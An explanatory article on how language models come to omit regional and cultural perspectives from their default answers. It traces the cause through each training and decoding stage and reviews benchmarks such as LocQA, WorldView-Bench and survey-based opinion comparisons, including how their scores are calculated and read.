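# Why AI text systems leave out regional perspectives by default, and how to find, correct and disclose the omissions

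## How a language model comes to favour the views of some places

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. People ask them about law, food, illness, work and family, often without mentioning where they live, so the reply has to rely on some assumption about place. For example, 911 is the correct number for an ambulance in the United States but not in France.

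A system's default answer is the one it gives when the user names no place, culture or viewpoint. A regional perspective consists of the facts, practices, interpretations or opinions that people in a country or region would bring to a question. An omission occurs when an answer leaves out a regional perspective that is relevant to the question. The ambulance question is locale-ambiguous because its correct answer depends on a place that it does not name. *LocQA*, the test in *Location Not Found* (2026), covers factual defaults of this kind but not values or moral norms. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) found that models often default to English-centric answers even when the user writes in another language.

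### One question and the stages it passes through

Questions of value are harder than questions about phone numbers, because no single answer is correct. Suppose a user types "Who should look after an ageing parent?" and nothing else. Suppose also that people around the world hold four views: the children should share the work, the duty falls to the eldest son and his wife, public services should step in, or the parent should pay for help out of savings.

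Public opinion on who should support older people varies by country and by the kind of support. For Pew Research Center's *Chapter 1. Global Public Opinion on Aging* (2014), interviewers in 21 countries asked who bears the greatest responsibility for older people's economic well-being. In Pakistan 77% named the family and in Kenya 59% named the government, while 53% of South Koreans and 46% of Americans named older people themselves. Views on daily help follow a different pattern. Janus and Koslowski (2019), in *Whose responsibility?*, used 2012 survey data on who should help with shopping, cleaning and laundry, and found that 68% of Americans favoured informal help, such as help from family, against 51% of Britons. Americans therefore seem more individualist about money than about household help.

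Any of the four views can drop out on the way to the user, and the first place is the training corpus, the body of text from which a model first learns to predict words. Most companies keep theirs private. The Allen Institute for AI does not, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, set out how it built one. The team started from 252.6 billion web documents. It threw out spam, very short pages and repetitive pages, and kept only documents that contained English, which left 38.8 billion; removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. It then raised the share of science and software pages, because small trial models did better on its benchmarks that way. An Urdu essay on what a son owes his mother goes at the language filter. A view that people mostly express at the dinner table was never on the web to begin with. Other developers keep many more languages, but every corpus has filters,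 and English starts with nearly half of the world's web addresses according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*

In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through the corpus while a learning procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. The result is called a base model. It can learn a view that is rare in the corpus and still give that view little probability. If the invented corpus has fifty pages on assisted living for every page on the eldest son's duty, the base model can continue either sort of text but rates the second as unlikely. Something similar happens with stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. In one small model, stereotyped preferences rose most sharply within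 the first 7% of pretraining and tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the corpus. Those tests used English sentence pairs about social groups, so they apply to regional omissions only by analogy.

No corpus settles every question, so a learner also relies on inductive bias, its built-in tendencies to choose some answers over others when the data do not decide between them. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give an example in which two learners see that "1,2 → 3" is valid and must guess what else is. One guesses "3,4 → 5", going by the number line. The other guesses "3,4 → 3", going by the characters it has already seen. Both rules fit the example. Learners need such a bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), following the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, explains that a learner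 with no basis for choosing beyond fit to its examples could never predict a new case.

The ageing parent example raises the same difficulty. Suppose every page on the subject in the invented corpus names its country. When a question names no country, the model could answer as the American pages do or explain that the answer depends on the country, and both rules fit the corpus. Inductive bias determines which rule the model follows, at least until later training gives it examples.

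A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on requests paired with good answers. This step, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, produces an instruction-tuned model. If the example answers about family mostly advise an open conversation and a comparison of local care homes, the model learns to give that kind of advice. The choice of examples can greatly change a model's answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained one base model separately on two sets of examples. The first set moved its answers on immigration 38 percentage points towards neutrality, and the second moved them 15 points towards support.

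Then comes preference tuning. People, or other AI models, compare candidate answers and mark the better one, and developers train the model to produce answers that such preference ratings favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model first learns to give each answer a score, usually on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

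Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The main model then learns to produce high-scoring answers without changing too much from its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In the invented case, suppose seven in ten raters prefer the open-conversation answer to the eldest-son answer. The open-conversation answer then leads by about 0.85 points for every future user. The three raters who disagreed may all have come from the same region, but the pooled score doesn't include that information.

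How often ratings do this is unclear. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference tuning rarely changed the stances set by instruction tuning, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. However, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a different tendency, a lean towards harmless options, through the training stages of one Olmo model and found that it stayed flat during instruction tuning, then jumped during preference tuning (DPO). A sister model trained on different preference data went through the same stages without acquiring the lean. It therefore seems unwise to guess from general principles which stage is responsible.

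The remaining stages happen during use, starting with the user's request. If the user asks for two sentences, there may be room for only one view, usually the most common one. Such an instruction is a stated user preference, which is something a user tells the system they want in a request, a settings page or stored memory. It applies to that user, whereas preference ratings come from other people or AI models before release and shape the answers everybody gets. The two are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data for one version of Olmo 3 to encourage concise replies, so a user of that version may get a short answer without having asked for one.

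Brevity also has benefits. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that longer answers are harder to read, and that adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of the whole answer.

Many assistants also retrieve documents, usually by web search, for the model to draw on. An English query about ageing parents may return a page of American care-home directories, which again leaves out the eldest son's role in caring for his parents. A better query could find sources that include it.

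The last step is decoding, which turns the model's word probabilities into one piece of text. Suppose the model gives 60% to the open conversation, 30% to the children sharing the work and 10% to the eldest son. (This is a simplification, because real models choose word by word.) A system set to always take the most likely option gives the open conversation every time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the system favours likely words. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 cuts the eldest son from 10% to about 2%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a set total, and drops the rest. If that total is 90%, the eldest son is never chosen.

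### Absent, unused or stereotyped

An answer that never mentions the eldest son doesn't show whether the model could have mentioned him. The perspective may be absent, meaning that no prompt brings out anything accurate about it, or it may be unused, meaning that the right prompt brings it out but the default answer omits it.

Veselovsky and colleagues give an example of local knowledge that a model has but doesn't use by default. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the colour of most pumpkins there. They also compared questions in English that named the user's country with the same questions in the local language without it. Naming the country usually raised the share of locally correct answers by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 for one small model in Bengali. The gap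 was smaller for larger models. Most of the questions offered just two options, one of them American, so the gap could be quite different in open conversation.

A model's weak skill in a language can also look like missing knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models across 13 locales on local and general questions, in English and in local languages. Many models did worse overall in the local language. After the analysis adjusted for that general weakness, the local language gave better access to local knowledge in nearly all settings.

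A model can also include a regional perspective but stereotype it. "In China the eldest son looks after his parents" presents one view as if everyone in China shared it. Some of the Chinese students in *Cross-cultural metathemes of Chinese and Japanese university students' perspective on parental care* held that filial piety makes all parental care the child's responsibility, while others called the special duty of the firstborn an old belief that should be abandoned. Naming the country in the prompt helps bring out unused perspectives, but it can make stereotyping worse. In experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, it made stories more alike and more stereotyped.

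*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) may show the same pattern in advice. Three assistants answered ten personal dilemmas for users from ten countries. On a five-point scale, their advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. For Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. The evidence is fairly weak because AI models did the scoring and their scores agreed only moderately. Also, the advice on one dilemma, about an eldest child living abroad, was compared with answers to a survey question about obedience, not about caring for parents.

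Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between omission, where a place never comes up, and simplification, where only one aspect of it comes up. They collected 280 travel recommendations. None was for a city in eastern, western or central Africa, and every recommendation in northern Europe was London. Such a count can't show whether a model lacks information about a place or has it but doesn't use it. A model that never recommends Nairobi might still describe it well if asked, and in that case giving it more text about Nairobi would be the wrong fix.

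### Western, region, country, language, culture

Researchers often treat language, country and culture as interchangeable. Of the papers surveyed in *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% used language as their main stand-in for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. Language is convenient because every request is written in one, while few requests state where the user is. But *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Culture also varies within countries. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, cites work on Indonesia that studied culture at the province level because a general national culture was so hard to define.

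"Western" is the loosest of the five. According to the Pew Research Center, Italians and Germans are far more likely to look to the government than to family for money in old age, while most Americans look to families or individuals. Calling an answer "Western" when it reflects American opinion hides the omission of Italian and German views. The right unit depends on the question. Ambulance numbers vary by country, but views on the eldest son's role may vary by religion, class, generation or village, and a national average will miss those differences.

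### When an omission matters

Nobody needs a Peruvian perspective on whether 17 is prime. For contested questions, one ideal is Overton pluralism, which *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as setting out several defensible views instead of a single canonical one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Breadth alone is a poor target, though, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs it with a second measure:

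- Coverage = views in the answer that people actually support ÷ all the views that people support
- Validity = views in the answer that people actually support ÷ all the views in the answer

If people hold four views on who should care for ageing parents, and an answer gives three of them plus two customs that nobody follows, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Both figures depend on who drew up the list of four. A panel in Ohio might leave out the view that the eldest son should do it, because they consider it indefensible, and then an answer that gave only the other three views would score perfectly.

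Someone responsible for a system would naturally test for omissions first, then trace their causes, correct them and disclose what remains. Testing means asking the same question with and without naming places, which shows what the default answer leaves out and whether the model could have supplied it. Tracing means finding the stage at which the perspective was lost. If the training corpus already contains a view but decoding discards it, adding training text will do little to help. After a correction, the same tests need to be repeated, partly to check that the correction hasn't replaced an omission with a stereotype. Disclosure is still needed because any answer short enough to read will leave something out, and it comes last because nobody can tell the user what is missing until the other steps are done.

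## Testing which places an answer leaves out

A test for omissions compares a system's default answers with the answers people in different places would give. The tester chooses questions, works with people from those places to list regional answers, asks the system the questions without naming a place, counts how many of the listed answers appear, and repeats the process with different wording. Published tests follow this outline loosely, and some of their most prominent numbers measure something other than omission.

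### Setting up a test

The questions should resemble what the system's users ask, and most should have answers that depend on place. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, suggest also checking whether a question leaves out something that would settle the answer, and whether someone could list all the valid answers. "What is the emergency number?" leaves out the country, but someone could list every country's number, so a tester can count how many appear. "Who should look after an ageing parent?" has no such list, so the tester has to sort answers into types, such as the eldest son or public services, and count the types. It also helps to include a few questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as whether 17 is prime, to check whether the system adds regional perspectives where they don't apply.

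The list of regional answers determines what counts as an omission, so it deserves most of the effort. For LocQA, the factual test in *Location Not Found*, a team mostly from Google hired 16 bilingual annotators, who translated the questions and looked up the answers for each country. A second annotator checked the work. The annotators had to keep the questions ambiguous about the country. For example, a Hebrew translator had to use the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have revealed that the question was about Israel. Annotators could also record that a question had no answer in some country, such as a question about presidents in a country that has never had one.

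A tester who speaks Spanish can look up the retirement age in 20 countries online, but not what families in Honduras think about eldest sons. For questions like the second, the tester needs several people from each place, preferably of different ages, religions and classes, who write down their answers before they see the model's. Ready-made lists take less work but are riskier. Kirsten and colleagues, who used Wikipedia's lists of people in various professions, warn that such lists are incomplete and may be biased.

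The tester then asks each question in a fresh conversation, with memory, saved preferences and location switched off. One reply per question is rarely enough, because each reply can be fine on its own while the replies as a group are narrow. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models ten times for a piece about a well-known member of some profession, they got between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Across 100 replies, models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, and Einstein came up most often. The tester also varies the wording, because a result that appears with only one phrasing may be due to that phrasing.

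Follow-up questions show whether the system could have supplied what it left out. The tester can ask about the place by name, or keep asking for another answer while ruling out the earlier ones, as Kirsten and colleagues did. In their most extreme case, ordinary prompting produced about 1% of the variety that repeated asking did. Repeated asking also produces mistakes. For one model, Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid, so the tester has to check the extra answers before concluding that the system had the knowledge.

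Counting by hand is slow, so most researchers have another language model do it and check a sample of its decisions. In LocQA, human checkers agreed with 92% of 80 decisions. That's reassuring, but the sample is small, and the true rate could be from about 86% to 98%. LocQA also repeated the scoring with a different model and got nearly identical results for bias towards the United States.

### LocQA, a test of local facts

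LocQA has 44 questions in 12 languages, each answered for 49 locales, for a total of 2,156 answers. The questions cover topics such as the currency, the retirement age, the shape of a stop sign and the first minister of defence. A locale is a country paired with a language, so Switzerland appears under both German and French. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each.

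The researchers asked 32 models the questions without giving them any instructions. The newest models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so current models may well score differently.

The main measure is

US bias = share of questions where the answer includes the US fact − share expected from overlap alone.

The subtraction accounts for facts that are the same in different places. According to LocQA's answer key, the legal drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right. The researchers calculated the bias separately for each of the 11 languages other than English and then averaged the results so that Spanish, with its 20 locales, would not dominate the overall figure.

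To illustrate the scoring, suppose a tester asks four questions in German, for which the relevant countries are Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

| Question | Germany | Austria | Switzerland | United States | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency? | euro | euro | franc | dollar | The euro |
| Dialling code? | +49 | +43 | +41 | +1 | +49 for Germany, +1 for the US |
| Seat of government? | Berlin | Vienna | Bern | Washington | Berlin |
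| Shape of a stop sign? | octagon | octagon | octagon | octagon | An octagon |

The US fact appears in two of the four answers, the ones on dialling codes and stop signs. Overlap alone would account for one of the four, the stop sign answer, because the other places' stop signs are octagons too. The US bias is therefore 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Four questions for each of three countries make 12 local facts. The model's answers are right on all four for Germany, two for Austria and one for Switzerland, so its coverage is 7 out of 12, or 58%. The model's worst fault by far is that a Swiss user gets only one correct answer in four, and the US bias measure doesn't capture this.

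LocQA has a second measure for imbalances of this kind. It divides each country's share of the matches in the model's answers by its share in the answer key, where facts that several countries have in common get extra weight. A ratio above 1 means the answers favour the country, and a ratio below 1 means they neglect it. Germany has 4 of the 7 matches, or 57%, against 35% in the key, a ratio of 1.63. Switzerland has 14% against 30%, a ratio of 0.48.

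Suppose another model lists the correct fact for all three countries each time. Its coverage is 100% and its US bias is 0. A third model replies to every question with "Which country do you mean?" Its coverage is 0% and its US bias is −0.25, the lowest possible score here. Asking may be the best response to an ambiguous question, so a tester should count such replies separately from both failures and successes.

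The US-bias formula can also mislead in Spanish, because LocQA counts the United States as one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales. Replies that correctly gave the fact for all 20 would always include the US fact, so they would look heavily biased. It seems best to read the score as a measure of how often American facts appear, and to calculate coverage separately.

#### What the models did

On average, the US fact appeared in 50% of answers, compared with an expected 26%, so the average US bias score was 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4.

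*Location Not Found* divides the American answers into types, and the types differ a lot in how much harm they do:

- **Intrusion** (17.5% of responses): the model gives the correct local fact and adds the American one for no good reason. Asked in Korean for a dialling code, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan.
- **Selection** (8.7%): several answers are valid and the model picks the one that matches the United States. An answer of 911 to a question in Spanish about the emergency number is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain.
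- **Erasure** (6.5%): the American fact replaces the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave 17 September 1787.
- **Framing** (1.4%): the model explains the local fact by comparing it with the United States.

Most of the remaining American answers were coincidences, like the octagon. Erasure and selection, the two types in which an American fact replaces one from elsewhere, make up about 15% of responses. An unnecessary +1 wastes a second or two for a reader in Seoul, while the wrong constitution misinforms a reader in Paris. The average of 0.24 weights both equally, so it probably overstates how much is left out because of the United States.

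The bias also varied by subject, from 0.30 for questions about the state and the country to 0.07 for leisure and culture and 0.05 for law. Leisure and culture had by far the greatest imbalance among countries that share a language, so avoiding American answers didn't mean treating the other countries evenly. These results are tentative because law and leisure had just three questions each.

Among countries that share a language, the larger ones generally did better. Answers in Spanish favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Answers in French favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In English, the United States did well and South Africa, Australia and New Zealand did badly.

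A country's ratio rose roughly logarithmically with its number of speakers, by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase. The logarithmic curve accounted for 41% of the variation between locales, compared with 14% for a straight line. More than half of the variation therefore has some explanation other than population.

#### Before and after instruction tuning

The researchers also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. To help the base models answer in the right form, they first showed both versions three sample questions about arithmetic, oceans and planets. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias. Larger models also tended to have a higher US bias, before and after tuning.

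However, tuning usually reduced the imbalance among countries that share a language. The likely reason for both changes is that tuned models list more answers. A base model might give one country's currency, while a tuned model might give three, often including the dollar. The increase in the number of answers correlated strongly with the rise in US bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in imbalance was weaker (0.47) and could be chance. *Location Not Found* calls the overall effect a "cultural alignment tax", which is rather harsh because the change also gave smaller countries a fairer share.

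#### When the question names the country

In another experiment, the researchers removed the ambiguity by starting the question with a label such as "Locale: Mexico". Among models that got more than 70% of answers right, the more accurate ones tended to give American facts in a larger share of their remaining mistakes (a correlation of 0.64).

The correlation suggests that American mistakes disappear more slowly than others as models improve. It doesn't show that better models make more American mistakes. Suppose one model gets 70% of answers right and 10% of its mistakes are American, while another gets 95% right and 20% of its mistakes are American. The first wrongly gives American facts in 3% of its answers and the second in 1%.

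#### Scores near zero

Falcon 3 may be an exception to the general pattern, but its score could also reflect missing answers. As the invented example showed, a model can lower its US bias by not answering. Across LocQA, the scoring model found no usable answer in 18.2% of responses, with rates ranging from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave more usable answers also had higher US bias (a correlation of 0.80).

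The researchers recalculated the scores without the unusable responses, and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Unusable responses therefore don't explain most of the differences between models, but they could still explain a particular low score. Anyone citing a model with a near-zero score as an example should check how often it answers and what its coverage is.

LocQA also took only one reply per question in each language, and 44 questions are too few to show much about a culture. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, compares factual questions to the leaves of a banyan tree, because a handful reveals almost nothing about the tree's health and there are too many to check them all.

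### Measuring variety in longer answers

Most of what people read from an assistant is longer than a single fact such as a dialling code, and nobody can write an answer key for an essay on the Berlin Wall. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted distinct claims instead. They chose 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as democracy, and the rest concerned people and events in 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, and collected 1.7 million replies from 27 models in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families.

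A language model then split each reply into single claims, 70 million in total. A smaller model grouped claims that mean the same thing by checking whether each implies the other. For example, "The Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Wall came down" belong in the same group. "The Wall fell in November 1989" doesn't, because it implies the other two but they don't imply it.

The researchers measured variety with Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for counting species:

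D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. D is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied, so a model with twice the score is twice as varied in this sense. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, D is about 2.6.

A repetitive source soon runs out of new claims while a varied one keeps producing them, so samples of equal size would understate the difference in variety between them. Wright and colleagues used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each source's range they had seen. They then cut the samples until each represented the same proportion of its source.

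#### More varied than before, less varied than search

Newer models were generally more varied than older ones, except for Qwen, and the increase was largest for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is good evidence that models don't inevitably become more uniform, although it covers only models released up to 2025.

All the models fell short of an ordinary web search. GPT-5, the best, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers had too few search results to capture the web's range as fully as they captured the models'. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask the same question 200 ways, so the comparison is about what a whole population of users might come across.

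Giving models web documents to draw on raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Scores fell as models got larger, with small models scoring about 219 points above medium ones and large models about 186 below. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves more. Another possible explanation is that small models make more things up. The measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so an invented date raises the score as much as a neglected fact does.

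#### Whose claims they were

Without web documents, topics from most countries got similar scores, though those from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher. Adding web documents raised scores much more for some countries than for others, with the largest gains for the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Gains were larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics). The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may have given them poorer material on other places.

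A diversity score can't show where the claims come from. A model could make a thousand different claims about the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie and take every one from British and American books. So Wright and colleagues also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language, for eight countries. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none.

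This part of the study bears most directly on regional omission, but all the requests were in English, which is a large limitation. Someone who asks about Brazilian history in Portuguese might get more of what the Portuguese article contains.

### Counting cultures and places

Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *WorldView-Bench*, tried to measure cultural balance directly. Their test has 175 open questions, such as whether countries should get back artefacts that others took in colonial times. GPT-4o goes through each answer, picks out the references to cultures, and assigns them to one of eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous or Others. The score is the entropy of the eight shares divided by its maximum:

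S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 8

The score is 0 if all the references fall into one class and 1 if they are spread evenly. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.13. Fanar, a model from Qatar, did about the same as the others, with only slightly more Islamic references.

In the terms that Wright and colleagues use, the average entropy score of 0.13 is equivalent to about 1.3 equally common classes out of eight. It should not be read as "13% culturally inclusive", which is how Mushtaq and colleagues describe it. The score is still very low, and Western references far outnumbered those to any other named culture.

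The large "Others" class is a problem because it combines references to smaller cultures with references that have no cultural content. An answer about diet that discusses only vitamins will score as badly as one that discusses only French cooking. It's hard to tell from the average how much of the imbalance comes from Western dominance and how much comes from answers that don't mention culture.

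High scores are also suspect. When the researchers told the models to draw on many traditions, the average doubled to 0.26. When they gave separate copies of GPT-4o the personas of different cultures and had another copy combine the results, the score reached 0.94. But the personas matched the classes used in the scoring, so a high score was almost guaranteed. A system could do just as well by adding a sentence each on Confucius, the Quran and African Ubuntu philosophy to every answer, even if those sentences were irrelevant or inaccurate. The test has no measure like validity, the share of an answer's views that people actually hold.

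Qadri and colleagues counted places instead of cultures, which leaves less to interpretation. None of the 280 replies they studied recommended travel to eastern, western or central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia or Micronesia. This is fairly solid evidence that these regions rarely come up, because a sample of that size would very probably include any region that appeared in more than about 1% of replies.

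The rest of their results don't fit a simple contrast between the West and everywhere else. Eastern Asia appeared in 41% of replies, level with western Europe and well ahead of North America at 22%. Paris made up 94% of the western European mentions, so most of western Europe was missing too. It's also unclear what the right figures would be, since more tourists go to Paris than to Polynesia and recommendations that reflect this aren't obviously mistaken.

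Some places appeared but were portrayed narrowly, which Qadri and colleagues call simplification. Southern Asia, for example, appeared mainly when the user wanted a spiritual experience. In a separate study, the researchers had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowdworkers marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities with the most descriptions about culture were in Western countries, while nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities with the most descriptions about the economy were in Africa or Asia.

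A test that only counts mentions would miss this kind of simplification. Every city got the same number of descriptions, and each sentence about Nigeria's GDP may have been true. A tester also needs to record how answers describe each place and compare the descriptions across places, since a single description of Lagos as a commercial centre is unremarkable.

### The lean towards Japan

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) give the clearest sign that models don't always default to the West. They wrote 1,320 questions on subjects from folklore to commodity markets and translated them into 23 other languages. Each question left the place blank and was followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." Eight models answered, and another model recorded which countries they chose.

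The models mostly chose a country where people speak the language of the question. The share of such responses ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. When the models chose other countries, Japan was the most common choice for five of the eight and tied with the United States for one. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and Command-R, chose the United States most often.

Across the full set of languages, Japan came up in only about 5% of responses, so "obsessed" is a bit strong. The lean was much more striking in English, where the models mentioned Japan in about 27% of responses and the United States in about 19%, even though the United States is an English-speaking country. The ranking also varied by subject, with the United States leading on geography and economics and Japan falling to third or fourth place on politics and history.

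The language of the question also affected variety. Questions in languages with a lot of text on the web, such as English and French, drew responses about many countries. Questions in Assamese drew responses about few, and 83% of those responses were about India, where Assamese is an official language. This might be exactly right for someone in Assam, but a tester who rewarded variety for its own sake would mark it down.

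Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight base models with their tuned versions, in English. Over the 1,320 questions, the base models mentioned the United States an average of 299 times and Japan 148 times. The tuned models mentioned the United States 343 times and Japan 341 times. The tuned models named more countries in total, but their mentions were more heavily concentrated on the most frequently named countries.

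The researchers could also test the intermediate training stages of the Olmo models, and the biggest change came with instruction tuning, before preference tuning. In one model, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the base models needed a different prompt and often gave no usable answer. This model's base version failed on 608 questions. But even among the questions it did answer, Japan came up only about 5% of the time, compared with about 32% after tuning.

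These findings don't contradict LocQA. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues told the models to pick a country, so their study showed which countries models use as examples. LocQA gave no such instruction and tested which country's facts a model gives a user who hasn't mentioned one. A model could choose Japan when asked for an interesting tradition and the United States when asked for an emergency number. The finding does rule out the simplest explanation, that models default to the same country for everything.

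### What each test would catch

Suppose an assistant always answers the question about ageing parents by recommending an open conversation and a look at local care homes, and never mentions the eldest son. LocQA wouldn't detect this, because it has only factual questions. It would be the right model for a team about to launch in Bolivia that wants to write its own questions to check whether users will get Bolivian phone numbers and holidays.

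Counting claims would give the assistant a low score for repeating itself, and would give the same low score to an assistant that only ever recommended the eldest son. The method is good for comparing versions of a system or checking whether web search makes answers more varied, but someone still has to read the claims to find out what is missing.

WorldView-Bench would probably count the care homes as "Western" or "Others", depending on GPT-4o's classification, and a passing reference to Confucius would raise the score without making the answer more useful. With the prompt that revealed the lean towards Japan, the assistant would have to choose a country. It might then describe Japanese family duties quite well, which would show that it had the knowledge but not that ordinary users ever see it.

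A test is sure to reveal that an answer leaves out the eldest son only if its reference list includes him. Someone who knows that families hold this view has to put him on the list, so downloading a benchmark isn't enough. Even then, a coverage score counts a view held by 5% of people the same as one held by 60%. Researchers have to compare the answer with opinion surveys to find out whether it gives each view about the right weight.

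## Testing opinions and values with surveys, and how far to trust the results

In cross-national surveys, interviewers ask a thousand or more people in each country the same questions. Researchers can also ask a language model these questions and calculate which country's answers are closest to the model's. The method is cheap and covers dozens of countries at once, and some of the best-known claims about language models' values are based on it.

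A survey measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's answers, not what the model leaves out. A model that picks "agree" when asked whether children should look after their parents might still describe four different views when a user asks an open question. A survey result is a reason to look for omissions on a topic, but someone still has to read the model's ordinary answers to find them.

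### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, an early and influential test with 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs about religion, politics, family and trust. The researchers gave the questions to one Anthropic model and compared the probability it assigned to each option with the share of people in each country who chose that option. The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

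A model's answers can be closer to one country's than to any other's and still differ widely from them. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. It would be odd to call the model's answer American when it nearly left out a view that so many Americans hold.

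Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used a similarity measure that is easy to work out by hand. For each question,

similarity = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

The distance, known as the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the country's. The final score is the average over all the questions.

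Suppose the statement is "Children should look after their ageing parents" and the answers are as follows.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| The model | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

To match the country, 30% of the model's answers have to move one step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and 10% have to move one step from "disagree" to "agree". The distance is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the similarity is 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87.

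A score of 0.87 does not mean 87% agreement, because a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.83. Small differences between countries' scores can therefore matter more than they appear to.

Liu and colleagues applied the measure to eight models, using 144 questions from the latest World Values Survey and answers from 66 countries and regions. They asked each model to write out a percentage for every option. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and its answers weren't especially close to China's.

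The model's answers were nearly as close to Chile's as to those of the United States, and surprisingly close to Mongolia's and Slovakia's. But Chile, Mongolia and Slovakia were even closer to the average of all the human answers, which makes the resemblance less strange. A country in the middle of world opinion will resemble any model that gives middling answers, whatever text the model learned from. Models seem prone to such answers. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the values that models attributed to different countries were all very close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension, and unlike the real survey results.

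Comparison with average human opinion is a better test than the raw ranking. On that test, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as expected, too close to some other rich countries, and too far from most countries, particularly developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. So a lean towards richer countries remains after the correction, at least for this model.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

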